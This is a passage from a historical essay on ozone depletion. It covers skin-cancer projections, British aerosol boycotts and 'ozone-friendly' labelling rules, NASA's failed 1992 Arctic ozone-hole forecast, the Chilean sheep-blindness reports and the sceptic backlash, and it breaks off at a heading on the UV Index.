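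The message also fitted what doctors were already seeing. Darrel Rigel, a New York dermatologist, told a congressional subcommittee in 1987 that melanoma had increased by 83 per cent in seven years. He offered no evidence that ozone loss had contributed, and because cancers take a long time to appear, it is very unlikely to have had a large effect by then. But someone who heard that figure in a hearing about CFCs could easily have connected the increase to ozone loss.

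The budget office predicted that developing countries would give skin cancer little weight, because dark skin protects against the common types. The treaty would eventually need those countries, so its supporters could not rely on the cancer argument alone.

A larger weakness is that people can protect themselves from skin cancer without doing anything about CFCs. A 5 per cent ozone loss raises burning ultraviolet by about 6 per cent. A sunbather can cancel that out by staying in the sun for 56 minutes instead of an hour, and a hat does far more. For one person, covering up is quicker, cheaper and more certain than a treaty, and health agencies were right to recommend it in later sun-safety campaigns. But the sociologist Andrew Szasz has argued that when people buy private protection against environmental dangers, such as bottled water, they feel safer and press less for public measures.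 A frightening warning about skin cancer could likewise lead people to buy sun cream and feel no need to press for controls on CFCs.

That does not seem to have happened in June 1987. People laughed at the private remedy, at least in public, and nobody prominent took it up. Doniger's reply suggests why. He accepted that people should wear hats in strong sun, but pointed out that crops and animals could not. The cancer warning had made ozone loss matter to individuals, but to defend regulation against Hodel's alternative, campaigners had to talk about other living things. It also helped them that Hodel was easy to mock. A respected doctor giving the same advice, with no mention of CFCs, might have met much less resistance.

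### Cancers caused and cancers avoided

Researchers have to calculate the number of cancers ozone loss has caused instead of counting them, because holidays, clothing, ageing populations and better diagnosis have changed the totals far more. In 1991 new studies showed faster ozone loss than expected, and the EPA projected 200,000 additional American deaths over the following half-century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Loss Figures Sharply Raised; 200,000 More Deaths Likely*. That is an average of 4,000 a year, when skin cancer was killing about 8,500 Americans annually.

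In 1996 a Dutch-led group under Harry Slaper published a lower-key but more useful estimate in *Nature*, comparing three scenarios for skin cancer in the United States and north-western Europe. With no restrictions, cases would quadruple by 2100. With only the cuts agreed in 1987, they would double. With the treaty as strengthened in Copenhagen in 1992, they would peak at almost 10 per cent above their earlier level around 2060, some 60 years after the lowest point for ozone.

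A second Dutch team calculated in 2013 that the treaty would be preventing about 2 million skin cancers a year worldwide by 2030. EPA now estimates that the treaty will prevent 443 million skin cancers, 2.3 million deaths and 63 million cataracts among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. That is more than four times as many cancers as in Claussen's 1987 draft, but nearly the same number of deaths. She expected one death for about every 50 cancers, compared with one for about every 190 in EPA's current estimate.

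These are comparisons with a world that never existed, and critics have attacked them for that. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, complains in *EPA's $32 Trillion Negligible Risk* that EPA put the benefits of its rules at between $8 trillion and $32 trillion although nobody had measured the predicted long-term rise in ultraviolet. But if the rules worked, the rise would never happen, so failing to find it cannot show that they were unnecessary. The critics would have a better case against the assumption that, without a treaty, companies would have gone on making more CFCs for decades whatever happened to the ozone layer. Alarmed governments or customers might have acted in some other way and prevented some of the same cancers.

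The estimates also differ on how much the 1987 agreement would have achieved by itself. Claussen expected that halving world production would prevent more than 90% of the extra cancers, while Slaper's group expected cases to double under the original treaty. The gap is partly due to countries outside the treaty and the slower timetable for developing countries. It is also partly due to the ozone models, since EPA's assessment, like the treaty talks, left out the Antarctic hole.

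## Environmental campaigns and "ozone-friendly" labels, 1987 to the early 1990s

In 1988 British campaigners asked people to reduce CFC use simply by buying a different spray can. The United States had banned most CFC sprays ten years earlier, but British manufacturers still used the gases widely. The environment secretary, Nicholas Ridley, told Parliament in January 1989 that aerosols accounted for 60 per cent of the CFCs used in the United Kingdom (Hansard, *HC Deb 25 January 1989 vol 145 cc1016-8*).

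### Friends of the Earth and the aerosol makers

Friends of the Earth had campaigned on ozone since the mid-1970s. Liz Peltz, its information officer, recalls in *Liz Peltz Celebrates 21 Years of Friends of the Earth* that politicians called the group scaremongers until the Antarctic hole became known. She also recalls that consumer pressure had been crucial to its campaigns against big-cat furs and whale products, both of which ended in import bans. For aerosols, the group gave shoppers lists of CFC-free sprays, pressed manufacturers to change propellants and threatened to boycott those that refused. Manufacturers could comply fairly easily, since American companies had already switched to gases such as butane.

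Retailers soon saw an advantage in being early. On 29 February 1988 the supermarket chain Sainsbury's (1988) issued a press release headed "Sainsbury's Announces An Ozone-Friendly First!" The chain was labelling its CFC-free aerosols, and it attached a list of the products to the release.

Three weeks later the Labour MP Allan Roberts told the House of Commons that Prince Charles had banned harmful aerosols from his household, and asked for a similar ban in Parliament. The Speaker objected to Roberts using the royal family's opinions to support an argument. Roberts also claimed that each 1 per cent of ozone lost would raise skin cancer by 5 to 7 per cent, at least twice the rate a United Nations panel estimated in 1991. John Wakeham, replying for the government on 21 March, preferred voluntary action. According to Hansard, he said the industry expected to phase out CFCs almost completely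 "within the next few years".

On 9 June, according to Hansard, a minister welcomed the industry's "recent" promise to end non-essential use of CFCs in aerosols by the end of 1989. A vague expectation had become an 18-month deadline in less than three months, which is good evidence that the campaign had some effect. But the manufacturers had other reasons to hurry, because that spring NASA reported ozone losses at northern latitudes and DuPont promised to stop making CFCs.

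Comparisons with other countries suggest that the campaign brought the change forward but was not its only cause. New Zealand's aerosol association announced the same end-1989 deadline in May 1988, according to an article from the Royal Society of New Zealand. About 70 per cent of the country's spray cans already used hydrocarbons. The Los Angeles Times' *EC Signs Pact to Cut Use of CFCs* reported that manufacturers across the European Community agreed in 1989 to cut their use of CFCs by 90 per cent by the end of 1990. British manufacturers had set their own deadline a year earlier than that.

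Peltz calls the campaign a successful boycott, but the promise came too early in 1988 for a long boycott to have hurt sales. The threat of one may have been enough, especially since a company could avoid it by changing the gas in its sprays. Shoppers did not give up sprays. FEA (2016), the European aerosol federation, says that production rose by 35 per cent during the 1980s, to 3 billion cans.

The prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, gave her well-known speech on the environment to the Royal Society on 27 September 1988, more than three months after ministers had welcomed the industry's promise. In *The Green Breakthrough of 1989*, a discussion among former campaigners, McKay and Mouhot argue that the speech mattered less for its content than for its effect on journalists and other politicians. One participant, Sara Parkin of the Green Party, credits the diplomat Crispin Tickell with giving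 Thatcher, a trained chemist, a paper on the chemistry of the upper atmosphere to read on a plane.

Jonathon Porritt of Friends of the Earth thought the scientific evidence had moved Thatcher. He also mentioned domestic pressure over waste and the countryside, and her wish to be an international stateswoman. A briefing prepared for her in February 1989 quotes his remarks (Margaret Thatcher Foundation, 1989). Neither Parkin nor Porritt mentioned shoppers and their spray cans. Thatcher's main contribution was diplomatic. She and Ridley called an international conference in London for March 1989 to press for deeper cuts.

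The industry seems to have kept its promise. In May 1989 the junior minister Virginia Bottomley told Parliament that 90 per cent of British aerosols would be free of CFCs by the end of the year, and that the rest were medical and industrial products without suitable substitutes (Hansard, 24 May). Walker (1990), in *Food Packaging and the Environment*, reported that fewer than 10 per cent contained CFCs by then. Walker worked for Friends of the Earth, which had an interest in claiming success, but her figure matches the industry's forecast.

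The effect on national CFC use was large. Suppose the remaining CFC sprays used a tenth of the amount that all sprays had used before:

Aerosols' share of former CFC use: 60% × 0.1 = 6%

Total cut: 60% − 6% = 54%

The Montreal Protocol required a cut of only 50 per cent from 1986 levels by the end of the 1990s. The calculation is rough because Ridley's 60 per cent refers to a later year, but the government reached a similar conclusion. According to Hansard, it expected in November 1989 to meet the target ten years early. Britain could therefore comply with the 1987 treaty without changing any refrigerators, as much because the treaty's target was modest as because of pressure from shoppers.

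### Foam boxes in America and warnings in Switzerland

American campaigners could not copy the British boycott, because few ordinary sprays still contained CFC propellants. Before banning these propellants, the United States had required a warning label on consumer aerosols that contained them, starting in February 1978, according to a government notice put online by the Reagan Library (2024).

Foam hamburger boxes and egg cartons became the new targets. In April 1988, 15 companies that used the most destructive CFCs in food containers agreed to stop by the end of the year (Los Angeles Times, *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*). McDonald's had been the first company to volunteer for a phase-out, as a witness confirmed during its libel case against two London activists (McSpotlight, *Day 010*, 1994 transcript). The main replacement, HCFC-22, still destroyed ozone, but only about a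 twentieth as much per kilogram as the CFCs it replaced.

A large corporate customer could change an industry faster than individual shoppers could. Julia Hailes (2020), in *TV clips CFCs and the ozone layer*, recalls that packaging manufacturers protested until they realised that McDonald's would buy elsewhere. She had co-written *The Green Consumer Guide* (1988), which sold over a million copies, and she calls the episode "a testament to the power of market forces". But market forces were not the only cause, because McDonald's was under public pressure and knew that governments had agreed to restrict CFCs.

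By March 1987, manufacturers in Switzerland already had to label products containing CFCs. Jörg Kachelmann told his television audience that the law still favoured industry, but that viewers could choose not to buy such products. British labels at first marked only products without CFCs, so shoppers could not tell whether an unlabelled can contained CFCs or came from a company that had not bothered with a label. In 1989 the British trade association recommended that its members label every can, whether or not it contained CFCs.

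### What an "ozone-friendly" can might contain

A spray could truthfully be labelled "CFC-free" without being "ozone-friendly". Some sprays contained methyl chloroform (also called 1,1,1-trichloroethane), a solvent used in glues and cleaners that destroys roughly a tenth as much ozone per kilogram as the main CFCs. The Montreal Protocol did not cover it until 1990. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) warned in a consumer guide that most people thought only of CFCs when asked what was destroying the ozone layer.

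American sprays could still legally contain CFCs after the 1978 ban, which covered propellants but not solvents or active ingredients, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). In Britain, the Liberal Democrat MP Malcolm Bruce complained in December 1989 that Woolworth was selling Silly String and artificial Christmas snow with "ozone-depleting properties". The minister did not mention Woolworth in his reply, according to that day's Hansard. He said that the industry intended at least 90 per cent of its products to be CFC-free by the end of the year, and that government policy was to phase out all CFC consumption by the end of the century.

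Companies also put true but unhelpful labels on products that had never contained CFCs. A common example was the "CFC-free" label on roll-on deodorants. In *How Green Was My Aerosol?*, Winward (1989), head of policy at the Consumers' Association, partly defended this label, pointing out that someone choosing between a spray and a roll-on might not know that roll-ons cannot contain CFCs. The label told that shopper something useful, though it did not help anyone choose between brands of roll-on.

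Perhaps the larger problem was the CFCs in products that carried no label. Ridley told Parliament that many of the CFCs in a refrigerator were in its foam insulation and were almost impossible to extract. There was also no practical way to destroy the foam safely. The New Zealand article estimated that aerosols made up only 31 per cent of the country's CFC and halon use, weighted by the damage each chemical did. Foams accounted for 27 per cent, and refrigerants and fire extinguishers for 20 per cent each. The article concluded that domestic consumers had "very little opportunity" to reduce CFC use by careful shopping.

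### Rules for the labels

The British government at first left labelling to manufacturers. In December 1988 it refused to make labels compulsory for aerosols, calling the question "best left to the operation of the market" (Hansard, 2 December). The following March a junior trade minister denied any plan to regulate environmental labels, but by August his department was consulting on how to regulate them.

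Winward's article explains why the market might not correct misleading labels by itself. When the Consumers' Association showed people an official-looking "environmentally friendly" sticker that a company had designed, over half thought products needed official approval to carry it. Winward also cited a report in *Marketing* magazine that more than 80 per cent of companies using environmental promotion did not intend to change their products. Some shoppers distrusted the labels and had begun avoiding labelled goods, which would also hurt companies that had made real improvements.

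Under the European agreement of 1989, aerosol manufacturers that still used CFCs after 1990 would have to print a blunter message, "Contains CFC Which Damages Ozone", on their cans. The agreement was voluntary and did not cover refrigerators or foam.

In 1991 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, settled cases against Zipatone, over a spray adhesive, and Jerome Russell Cosmetics, over hair products. Both companies had advertised products as safe for the environment or the ozone layer, although the products contained methyl chloroform, which depletes ozone. The FTC's environmental marketing guides, issued in July 1992, treated "ozone-friendly" as deceptive on any product containing an ozone-depleting substance, even if the product had no CFCs.

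The guides also gave the example of an "ozone-friendly" air freshener whose ingredients could contribute to smog. The product might not harm the stratosphere, but the FTC thought buyers would take the phrase to mean it was safe for the atmosphere as a whole. The guides described which claims the FTC was likely to challenge under its general powers against deception, but were not themselves law.

In 1990, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require warning labels on products containing CFCs, methyl chloroform or the other most damaging substances. From May 1993, the label had to name the chemical and say that it "harms public health and environment by destroying ozone in the upper atmosphere". Products made with these chemicals usually needed a warning too, even if none remained in the finished article. The rule extended warnings beyond aerosols to refrigerators and many other products,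 but it took effect less than three years before industrial countries were due to stop producing CFCs.

### Did shopping support regulation or replace it?

*How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (González and Zaelke, 2025) lists consumer boycotts alongside science, public policy and new technology as causes of the ozone layer's recovery. Boycotts arguably helped because a small purchase made a remote problem feel manageable. In the discussion edited by McKay and Mouhot, Hailes said it was tremendously important to connect a global danger with aerosols, refrigerators and foam packaging. People who acted on that connection might then have been more willing to support controls.

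A stronger argument, which does not depend on what shoppers felt, is that a company that has stopped using CFCs has less reason to oppose limits on them. The European Community had resisted strong controls before the 1987 treaty, but by January 1989 Ridley was calling for a worldwide cut of at least 85 per cent. That position must have been easier to take because the largest group of British CFC users had already agreed to change. DuPont's decision and the new evidence from Antarctica also made it easier, so the timing does not show how much the campaign contributed.

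In one case, though, consumer action clearly replaced a law, because the boycott had worked so well that ministers could use its success as a reason not to legislate. In June 1989 the Labour MP Bob Cryer asked whether the government would ban CFC aerosols. Bottomley answered that manufacturers were on course to meet their promise and that legislation was "not needed in the circumstances" (Hansard, 22 June).

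Ridley's better argument against product bans was that after the American aerosol ban, CFCs had gone into other uses and production had increased. Time's *Deadly Danger In a Spray Can* also describes total production continuing to grow, partly because other countries kept using CFC sprays. His objection applies equally to a boycott. If shoppers stop buying CFC sprays, manufacturers can sell the gas to refrigerator makers unless governments limit total supply. The treaty set that limit, and without it other uses could have offset the reduction in aerosols.

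The Third Bit's blog post *Lessons from Ozone* denies that consumers switching to pump-action hairspray had much to do with protecting the ozone layer. It credits binding limits, trade sanctions and money for developing countries. But NRDC says that millions of Americans spontaneously stopped using CFC sprays after 1974, and American household use of CFCs fell by 20 per cent before the ban, which suggests that consumers had some effect. The blog post is more convincing about what happened after people gave up CFC sprays, because shoppers had little influence over industrial solvents, fire extinguishers or factories in other countries.

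The historian Finis Dunaway criticises campaigns about personal habits more broadly, arguing that they turn attention away from the industries responsible. A well-known example is a 1971 American television advertisement in which an actor dressed as a Native American weeps at the sight of litter. Packaging and drinks companies supported the organisation behind it, and its message was that people cause pollution and can stop it. In May of the same year, Friends of the Earth in Britain instead held a manufacturer responsible for waste, returning 1,500 non-returnable bottles to the headquarters of the drinks company Schweppes.

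The aerosol boycott was more like the bottles, because shoppers put pressure on manufacturers, and once the manufacturers changed, nobody had to look for a less harmful product in the shop. Other campaigners went straight to the chemical producers. The Global Nonviolent Action Database records that Greenpeace docked a boat at a plant owned by the German company Hoechst, called DuPont "Ozone Killer No 1" and sent lists of Hoechst's products to doctors and hospitals to start a boycott.

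Dunaway's criticism fits the labels better. Someone who bought an "ozone-friendly" deodorant could reasonably feel that they had done their part, although 40 per cent of British CFC use was not in aerosols. There is experimental evidence that such a feeling can weaken support for policy. In 2017 the political scientist Seth Werfel reported that, in experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan, those he first asked what they had done to save energy were less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions. No one seems to have tested this with aerosols in 1988, when the treaty was already in place and changing products cost shoppers little.

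The Green Party won 15 per cent of the British vote in the European elections of June 1989, when the aerosol phase-out was well under way, so switching to ozone-friendly products did not obviously make voters lose interest in politics. McKay and Mouhot warn against reading too much into an election that most voters cared little about, and the environment was in the news for many reasons besides ozone. Interest also faded during the 1990s, when the share of people in Britain who said they belonged to an environmental group fell from 5.9 per cent in 1990 to 1.5 per cent at the end of the decade.

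It is even harder to tell whether shoppers would have accepted controls that cost them money. Winward reported that 81 per cent of subscribers to the consumer magazine *Which?* said they would pay more for green products. But these subscribers are not typical of the public, and they could say this without having to pay anything. In a separate survey by the Consumers' Association, only a fifth of people who shopped for their households mentioned the environment as a reason for choosing a brand.

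The association between spray cans and ozone loss outlasted the use of CFCs in the cans. About 20 years after the treaty, the columnist Siegle wrote in *Two decades on and aerosol guilt is justifiably alive and well* that dangerous propellants were still in circulation "in all types of products". According to FEA, European consumer aerosols had contained no CFCs since 1989, apart from a few medical products such as asthma inhalers.

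## The 1992 Arctic warning, the sheep of southern Chile and the backlash

At the start of 1992, industrial countries had until 2000 to stop producing CFCs, and the only known ozone hole was over Antarctica. On 3 February NASA told reporters that another could form that spring over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere, but none did. Critics of ozone science got some of their best material from this failed forecast and from stories of animals going blind in southern Chile.

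### Chlorine over Maine and London

NASA based its warning on chlorine monoxide, not on any new loss of ozone. Chlorine monoxide forms when chlorine freed by the polar clouds reacts with ozone in sunlight. The clouds need air colder than about −78 °C, according to Physics Today's *Arctic Measurements Indicate the Chilly Prospect of Ozone Depletion* (1992). They also trap the nitrogen compounds that would otherwise return the chlorine to harmless forms. Air with a lot of chlorine monoxide can therefore destroy ozone, but how much it destroys depends on how long the cold lasts after the Sun returns.

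An expedition of 80 observers had been measuring the northern stratosphere since October 1991. On 20 January 1992, a converted spy plane flew from Bangor into the polar vortex, which had temporarily drifted as far south as Maine. Its instruments recorded 1.5 parts per billion of chlorine monoxide, about 50 per cent more than anyone had found over Antarctica. The normal summer level at middle latitudes is about 0.02 parts per billion. A satellite had already found about 1 part per billion over London, Moscow and Amsterdam on 11 January, according to *UARS shows high ozone depletion over populated area*, a release from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

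The scientists had planned to finish their analysis in late March but found the results too alarming to hold back, according to a *Washington Post* report in the Roanoke Times (1992). They estimated that such air could lose 1 or 2 per cent of its ozone a day for brief periods. Parts of the Northern Hemisphere could lose 30 to 40 per cent of their ozone, "weather conditions permitting".

A simple calculation shows how much depended on the weather. If ozone falls by a fixed percentage each day:

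Share remaining = (1 − daily loss)^days

Ozone loss takes about 18 days to reach 30 per cent at a rate of 2 per cent a day, and about 51 days to reach 40 per cent at 1 per cent a day. The forecast therefore depended on weeks of nearly continuous destruction, but the scientists expected the high rates only for brief periods.

They attached conditions to their public statements but also used strong language. Joe Waters, who ran the satellite instrument, said that sustained chlorine levels could lead to significant loss, "perhaps even to an ozone hole over the Arctic". Michael Kurylo, who managed NASA's upper-atmosphere research, said, "Everybody should be alarmed about this." Readers could not tell from "weather conditions permitting" whether the chance of a hole was one in ten or nine in ten.

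### A hole over Kennebunkport

*Time* put the story on its 17 February cover. Its article, *The Ozone Vanishes* (1992), opened by declaring that "danger is shining through the sky" and that the threat was "here and now". Much further down, it said that there would be no hole that year if the vortex broke up before the Sun returned. The *Science News* headline, *Northern Ozone Hole Deemed Likely* (1992), left out this condition.

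Al Gore, then a senator from Tennessee, had just published *Earth in the Balance*, in which he asked how teaching children to fear the sky would affect them. He used the forecast to press President Bush, whose family had a house at Kennebunkport in Maine. "Now that there's the prospect of a hole over Kennebunkport," Gore said, perhaps Bush would comply with the law. The law, which Congress passed in 1990, called for a faster phase-out if new evidence showed a greater threat. In the week of the announcement, the Senate voted 96 to 0 that the evidence was strong enough. Bush then moved the American deadline for phasing out CFCs from 2000 to the end of 1995.

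Other governments had to decide what to tell worried citizens. A Danish official went on television to ask people to wear hats and sunscreen and not to panic. According to the campaign newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, Environment Canada recommended keeping everyone under 18 indoors throughout the spring, then replaced this within a week with advice to use "normal prudence".

### What the ozone did that spring

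The Arctic stratosphere warmed unusually early. On 30 April the expedition's scientists reported that an abrupt warming in late January had stopped the clouds from forming and prevented a hole, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Heat Wave' Over Arctic Slows Ozone Depletion* (1992). Physics Today dates the break in the cold to mid-January. Temperatures had been low enough for the clouds, on and off, over a 39-day period, compared with 68 days in an average winter.

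On either date, the weather had turned warmer before NASA held its press conference, but the danger may not have passed. Toohey, Avallone and colleagues (1993), in *The seasonal evolution of reactive chlorine in the northern hemisphere stratosphere*, measured chlorine monoxide falling during February as nitrogen compounds bound the chlorine again. Plenty of reactive chlorine may have remained on 3 February, and another cold spell could have freed more. But an announcement a few weeks later would probably have been much calmer.

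Ozone was still unusually low that spring, with average levels over the Northern Hemisphere the lowest in the 13 years of TOMS measurements. The shortfall over northern Europe, Russia and Canada was 12 per cent, according to WMO figures in Down To Earth's *Ozone layer drops to lowest recorded level* (1992). By the rule relating ozone to sunburning ultraviolet, that would mean about 17 per cent more of this radiation than usual for the season.

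Winds normally carry extra ozone into the Arctic in winter, which can mask chemical losses. To measure those losses, the researchers compared ozone with other gases that travel in the same air but do not react with it there. They found that chemical reactions had destroyed about 20 per cent of the ozone at altitudes of 16 to 17 kilometres, a thin part of the ozone layer.

The early warming may not fully explain why no hole formed. The next winter, the stratosphere stayed cold through February and chlorine monoxide stayed high into early March, yet Waters reported, "We do not see an obvious Arctic ozone hole." He wondered whether the loss had been spread thinly over a wide area, according to JPL's *Ozone destroying chlorine exist longer this year than last* (1993).

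The word "hole" was part of the trouble, because the Arctic starts with much more ozone than the Antarctic. At Barrow in Alaska the March average was 413 Dobson units, according to Minnesota Daily's *Ozone measurements reach all time low*, a report on a later spring when levels there fell below 300. If Barrow had lost 40 per cent, the worst case in the 1992 forecast, it would still have had about 248 units, which is above the 220 that marks the edge of the Antarctic hole. NASA could therefore have been right about the size of the loss without there being a hole by the usual definition.

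The warning for the spring of 1992 was wrong, but the underlying worry was sound. Kerr (1992) gave the scientists' position in his title, *Ozone hole. Not over the Arctic-for now*. James Anderson of Harvard, who led the science on the expedition, had said that a northern hole would almost certainly appear within a few years. Severe losses did follow in some cold winters. NASA (2000) reported that 60 per cent of the ozone at an altitude of about 18 kilometres near the North Pole had disappeared during the previous winter.

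### Sheep, cattle and sunburn near Punta Arenas

Punta Arenas, a Chilean city of about 110,000 people at 53 degrees south, sometimes lies beneath the edge of the Antarctic hole. Journalists went there in the early 1990s to report on life under it. One rancher said conjunctivitis had blinded half of his 1,200 cattle so badly that they crashed into each other "like bumper cars", according to a *Wall Street Journal* dispatch quoted in Watchtower. A local vet claimed temporary blindness was affecting more and more sheep. Bedrich Magas, an electrical engineer who campaigned for attention and research money, called the radiation "AIDS from the sky" in *Life under the ozone hole*, a magazine report that also quoted sceptics.

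These stories soon spread far beyond Chile. The *New York Times* mentioned sheep and rabbits with cataracts in 1992, and Gore wrote in his book that hunters were finding blind rabbits and fishermen were catching blind salmon. According to the meteorologist Masters in *The Skeptics vs. the Ozone Hole*, ABC television repeated the story in July 1993. In Punta Arenas, some parents kept their children indoors from 10 a.m. to 3 p.m., and football practice moved to later in the day.

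A team of American and Chilean researchers, partly funded by the US Environmental Protection Agency, went to the city in 1992 to investigate. *Ocular and dermatologic health effects of ultraviolet radiation exposure from the ozone* (Schein, Vicencio and colleagues, 1995) describes how they searched the city's eye and skin clinic records for conditions that extra UV-B might cause, and compared periods of known ozone loss with other periods. They also examined the eyes of representative groups of animals and estimated how much UV-B had reached the ground when the ozone was thinnest.

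Neither patient visits nor conditions attributable to UV-B had increased during the periods of ozone loss. On some days UV-B had been 1.6 to 2.3 times its usual strength, but the excess added only 1 per cent to the year's total, equal to three or four average days. The ozone hole arrives in spring, when the Sun over Patagonia is still fairly weak, so even double the usual dose may not be large.

According to *Fear of the ozone hole in Chile*, an account of the team's findings in the Basque science magazine Elhuyar, on some farms two-thirds of the sheep examined had conjunctivitis and 13 per cent had cataracts, though none was blind. The researchers blamed an ordinary infection. They found no link between the ozone hole and eye disease in people either, even in shepherds and fishermen, who spend far more time outdoors than most. The ranchers knew that ultraviolet had increased and could see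 that their animals were sick, so it was reasonable, though mistaken, to think that one had caused the other.

The study was better at rejecting the stories of blindness than at ruling out all harm. The researchers said they could not judge long-term effects, which would include most cancers. A count of clinic visits could also miss a few people who got sunburned on one bad day.

*Chilean Links Ozone Loss to Skin Ailments* (Los Angeles Times, 2002) reports that Jaime Abarca, the region's only dermatologist, treated eight people for sunburn on Sunday 5 December 1999, when the ozone hole was over the city. He had never seen that many in a whole year. That spring he also saw six people with blistering burns, which he had not seen before in 15 years of practice. Abarca and two climatologists believed these were the first skin injuries directly connected to ozone loss.

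His cases don't contradict the 1995 study. One clear day under the hole can burn people who are not used to covering up, even if their yearly exposure hardly changes. But other things about the outbreak were unusual too. The two days with the greatest ozone losses that spring were both Sundays with little cloud, and one coincided with a four-hour car race that kept spectators outside. People in Punta Arenas still receive less ultraviolet over a year than people in Washington, D.C.

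### The critics and where they got their claims

The best-known American critic was the radio host Rush Limbaugh. According to *The ozone backlash* (Taubes, 1993), he regularly called the theory that CFCs destroy ozone a hoax, "balderdash and poppycock". In a best-selling book he relied on Dixy Lee Ray, a zoologist who had governed Washington state and chaired the Atomic Energy Commission. Sports Illustrated reported that Ray's *Trashing the Planet* (1990) and *Environmental Overkill* both relied heavily on articles by Rogelio Maduro, an editor at a magazine linked to the political extremist Lyndon LaRouche. Maduro believed that DuPont was behind the campaign against CFCs because it wanted to sell the substitutes.

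All three said that volcanoes, not CFCs, supplied the chlorine in the ozone layer. As evidence, Ray said that an Alaskan eruption in 1976 had released 289 million tons of hydrogen chloride, but that figure was an estimate for a Californian volcano that had erupted 700,000 years earlier. In any case, measurements of hydrogen chloride in the stratosphere had already ruled out volcanoes as a major source. Satellite data later showed fluorine gases building up worldwide as CFCs broke down, according to a NASA release hosted by Iowa State University. Sea spray and volcanoes could not easily explain that buildup.

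The claim may have seemed plausible because volcanoes do affect ozone in another way. As scientists said at the time, droplets from the June 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo gave chlorine from CFCs more surfaces to react on. The extra reactions probably made ozone loss worse at middle latitudes.

In 1992 the libertarian magazine *Reason* published a more careful attack, Ronald Bailey's *The Hole Story*. Bailey accepted that CFCs contributed to the Antarctic hole and that phasing them out made sense, but he objected to the alarm and to the earlier deadline. One NASA scientist told him that the agency had "really jumped the gun", and another said the announcement was perhaps premature.

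This was the sceptics' strongest point, and it is correct whatever one thinks of CFCs. NASA publicised a forecast before the season was over and before its own scientists had finished the analysis. The agency's best defence is that a warning about the spring would have been useless if it came afterwards. That justifies speaking early but does not explain why the public heard so little about how likely the hole was.

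Bailey was also right that some predictions of damage relied on the most frightening result available. Campaigners often cited a 25 per cent drop in the yield of soybeans exposed to as much ultraviolet as a 16 per cent ozone loss would let through. Alan Teramura, the botanist who found the drop, told Bailey that the soybean variety was very sensitive, and that 41 of the 100 crop varieties he had tested tolerated the extra ultraviolet or were unaffected by it.

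Other parts of the article were weaker. Bailey compared a 5 per cent loss of ozone to moving 60 miles south, which nobody would think dangerous. That is a fair comparison for one person, but across the United States a lasting loss of that size would eventually cause about 48,000 more cases of skin cancer a year, by the calculation used earlier.

He also repeated a claim that the ozone scientist G. M. B. Dobson had found only 150 units over Halley in the 1950s, long before CFCs could have had an effect. Masters explains that Dobson had reported levels about 150 units below those of the Arctic spring, which was normal for Antarctica. Somebody had mistaken this difference for the ozone level itself. Bailey's other early "hole", in French data from 1958, was the result of faulty measurements.

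His suggestion about motives was harder to test. He wrote that the announcement was "exquisitely timed" to help NASA's budget request, and Gore chaired the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the agency. Timing alone is poor evidence of such a motive, since the record reading had come only two weeks before the press conference. A CFC industry magazine had made a similar charge in 1975, suggesting that competition for research grants was driving the politics of ozone.

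### The replies

Sherwood Rowland, by then president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, devoted his 1993 presidential address to the problem. In *President's lecture* (Rowland, 1993), he tried to separate scientific truth, which develops slowly by trial and error, from myths that arise from bad information, bad intentions or ignorance. He took nearly all his examples from ozone depletion and the greenhouse effect, and in the lecture's full title he called for scientists to communicate with the public.

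*Science* and *Chemical & Engineering News* also published rebuttals. The American Chemical Society issued a press release disputing an April 1993 *Washington Post* story that suggested environmentalists exaggerated ozone loss. *Sports Illustrated* observed that most of these replies appeared in specialist publications, while Limbaugh had a mass audience. Some scientists had also joined the critics. Derek Barton, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, was one of about a dozen who signed a petition to repeal the Montreal Protocol.

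Scientists who wanted to correct the public's picture had to argue against both exaggeration and denial. Osmund Holm-Hansen, a marine ecologist who studied the effects of ultraviolet light in Antarctica, complained in The Christian Science Monitor's *Antarctica Lab Researches Effects of the Ozone Hole* that people imagined "a laser beam of radiation" coming through an opening in the sky. He was not denying ozone loss, but a scientist who admitted that the sheep had an infection could easily sound like a supporter of Limbaugh.

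### What the failed forecast cost

The false alarm does not seem to have hurt the phase-out, and it may have sped it up. Bush kept the earlier date after the hole failed to appear, and in November the treaty's parties adopted almost the same deadline for all industrial countries. Bailey thought the Senate vote had forced Bush to act. Painter, writing in the Australian socialist newspaper *Green Left Weekly*, also believed that the NASA findings had prompted the president to act. They agreed despite being far apart politically, but neither offers evidence from inside the White House. Bush also had other reasons to act, since Germany had already promised to stop production by 1995 and studies in 1991 had shown faster ozone losses over the United States.

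Any loss of trust is much harder to establish. A good test would compare answers to the same question about ozone scientists or NASA from before February 1992 and after April. Bailey cites a poll in which 94 per cent of Americans had heard that the ozone layer was thinning, but it cannot show whether people noticed that no hole appeared, or felt misled.

The backlash began before the forecast. In 1975 DuPont paid for newspaper advertisements questioning the evidence, and Ray's first book appeared in 1990. The mistaken forecast gave existing critics a true story to tell alongside their false ones, which may have made the false ones more believable.

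The critics still had influential allies in Congress in 1995. At a House hearing that September, the Republican congressman John Doolittle said the science was open to debate. When a Democrat asked which peer-reviewed work he had relied on, he refused to get involved in "a mumbo-jumbo of peer-reviewed documents". Tom DeLay, the third-ranking Republican in the House, opposed the American ban on producing most CFCs but had not read the latest international assessment. The ban still took effect at the end of the year, as Bush had promised.

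## The UV Index and sun-safety campaigns

Environment Canada reportedly changed its advice on keeping children indoors within a week of NASA's Arctic warning in February 1992, but neither version told parents what to do on a particular day. On 27 May the department began forecasting the strength of the next day's ultraviolet light as a single number, the UV Index. *Ozone and UV Public Awareness Programs* (Kerr, McElroy and Wardle, 1997) describes the index as a response to public concern about falling ozone. That spring the department also started Ozone Watch, a weekly report on the ozone layer over Canada, but only the index spread around the world.

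### From Canada to the World Health Organization

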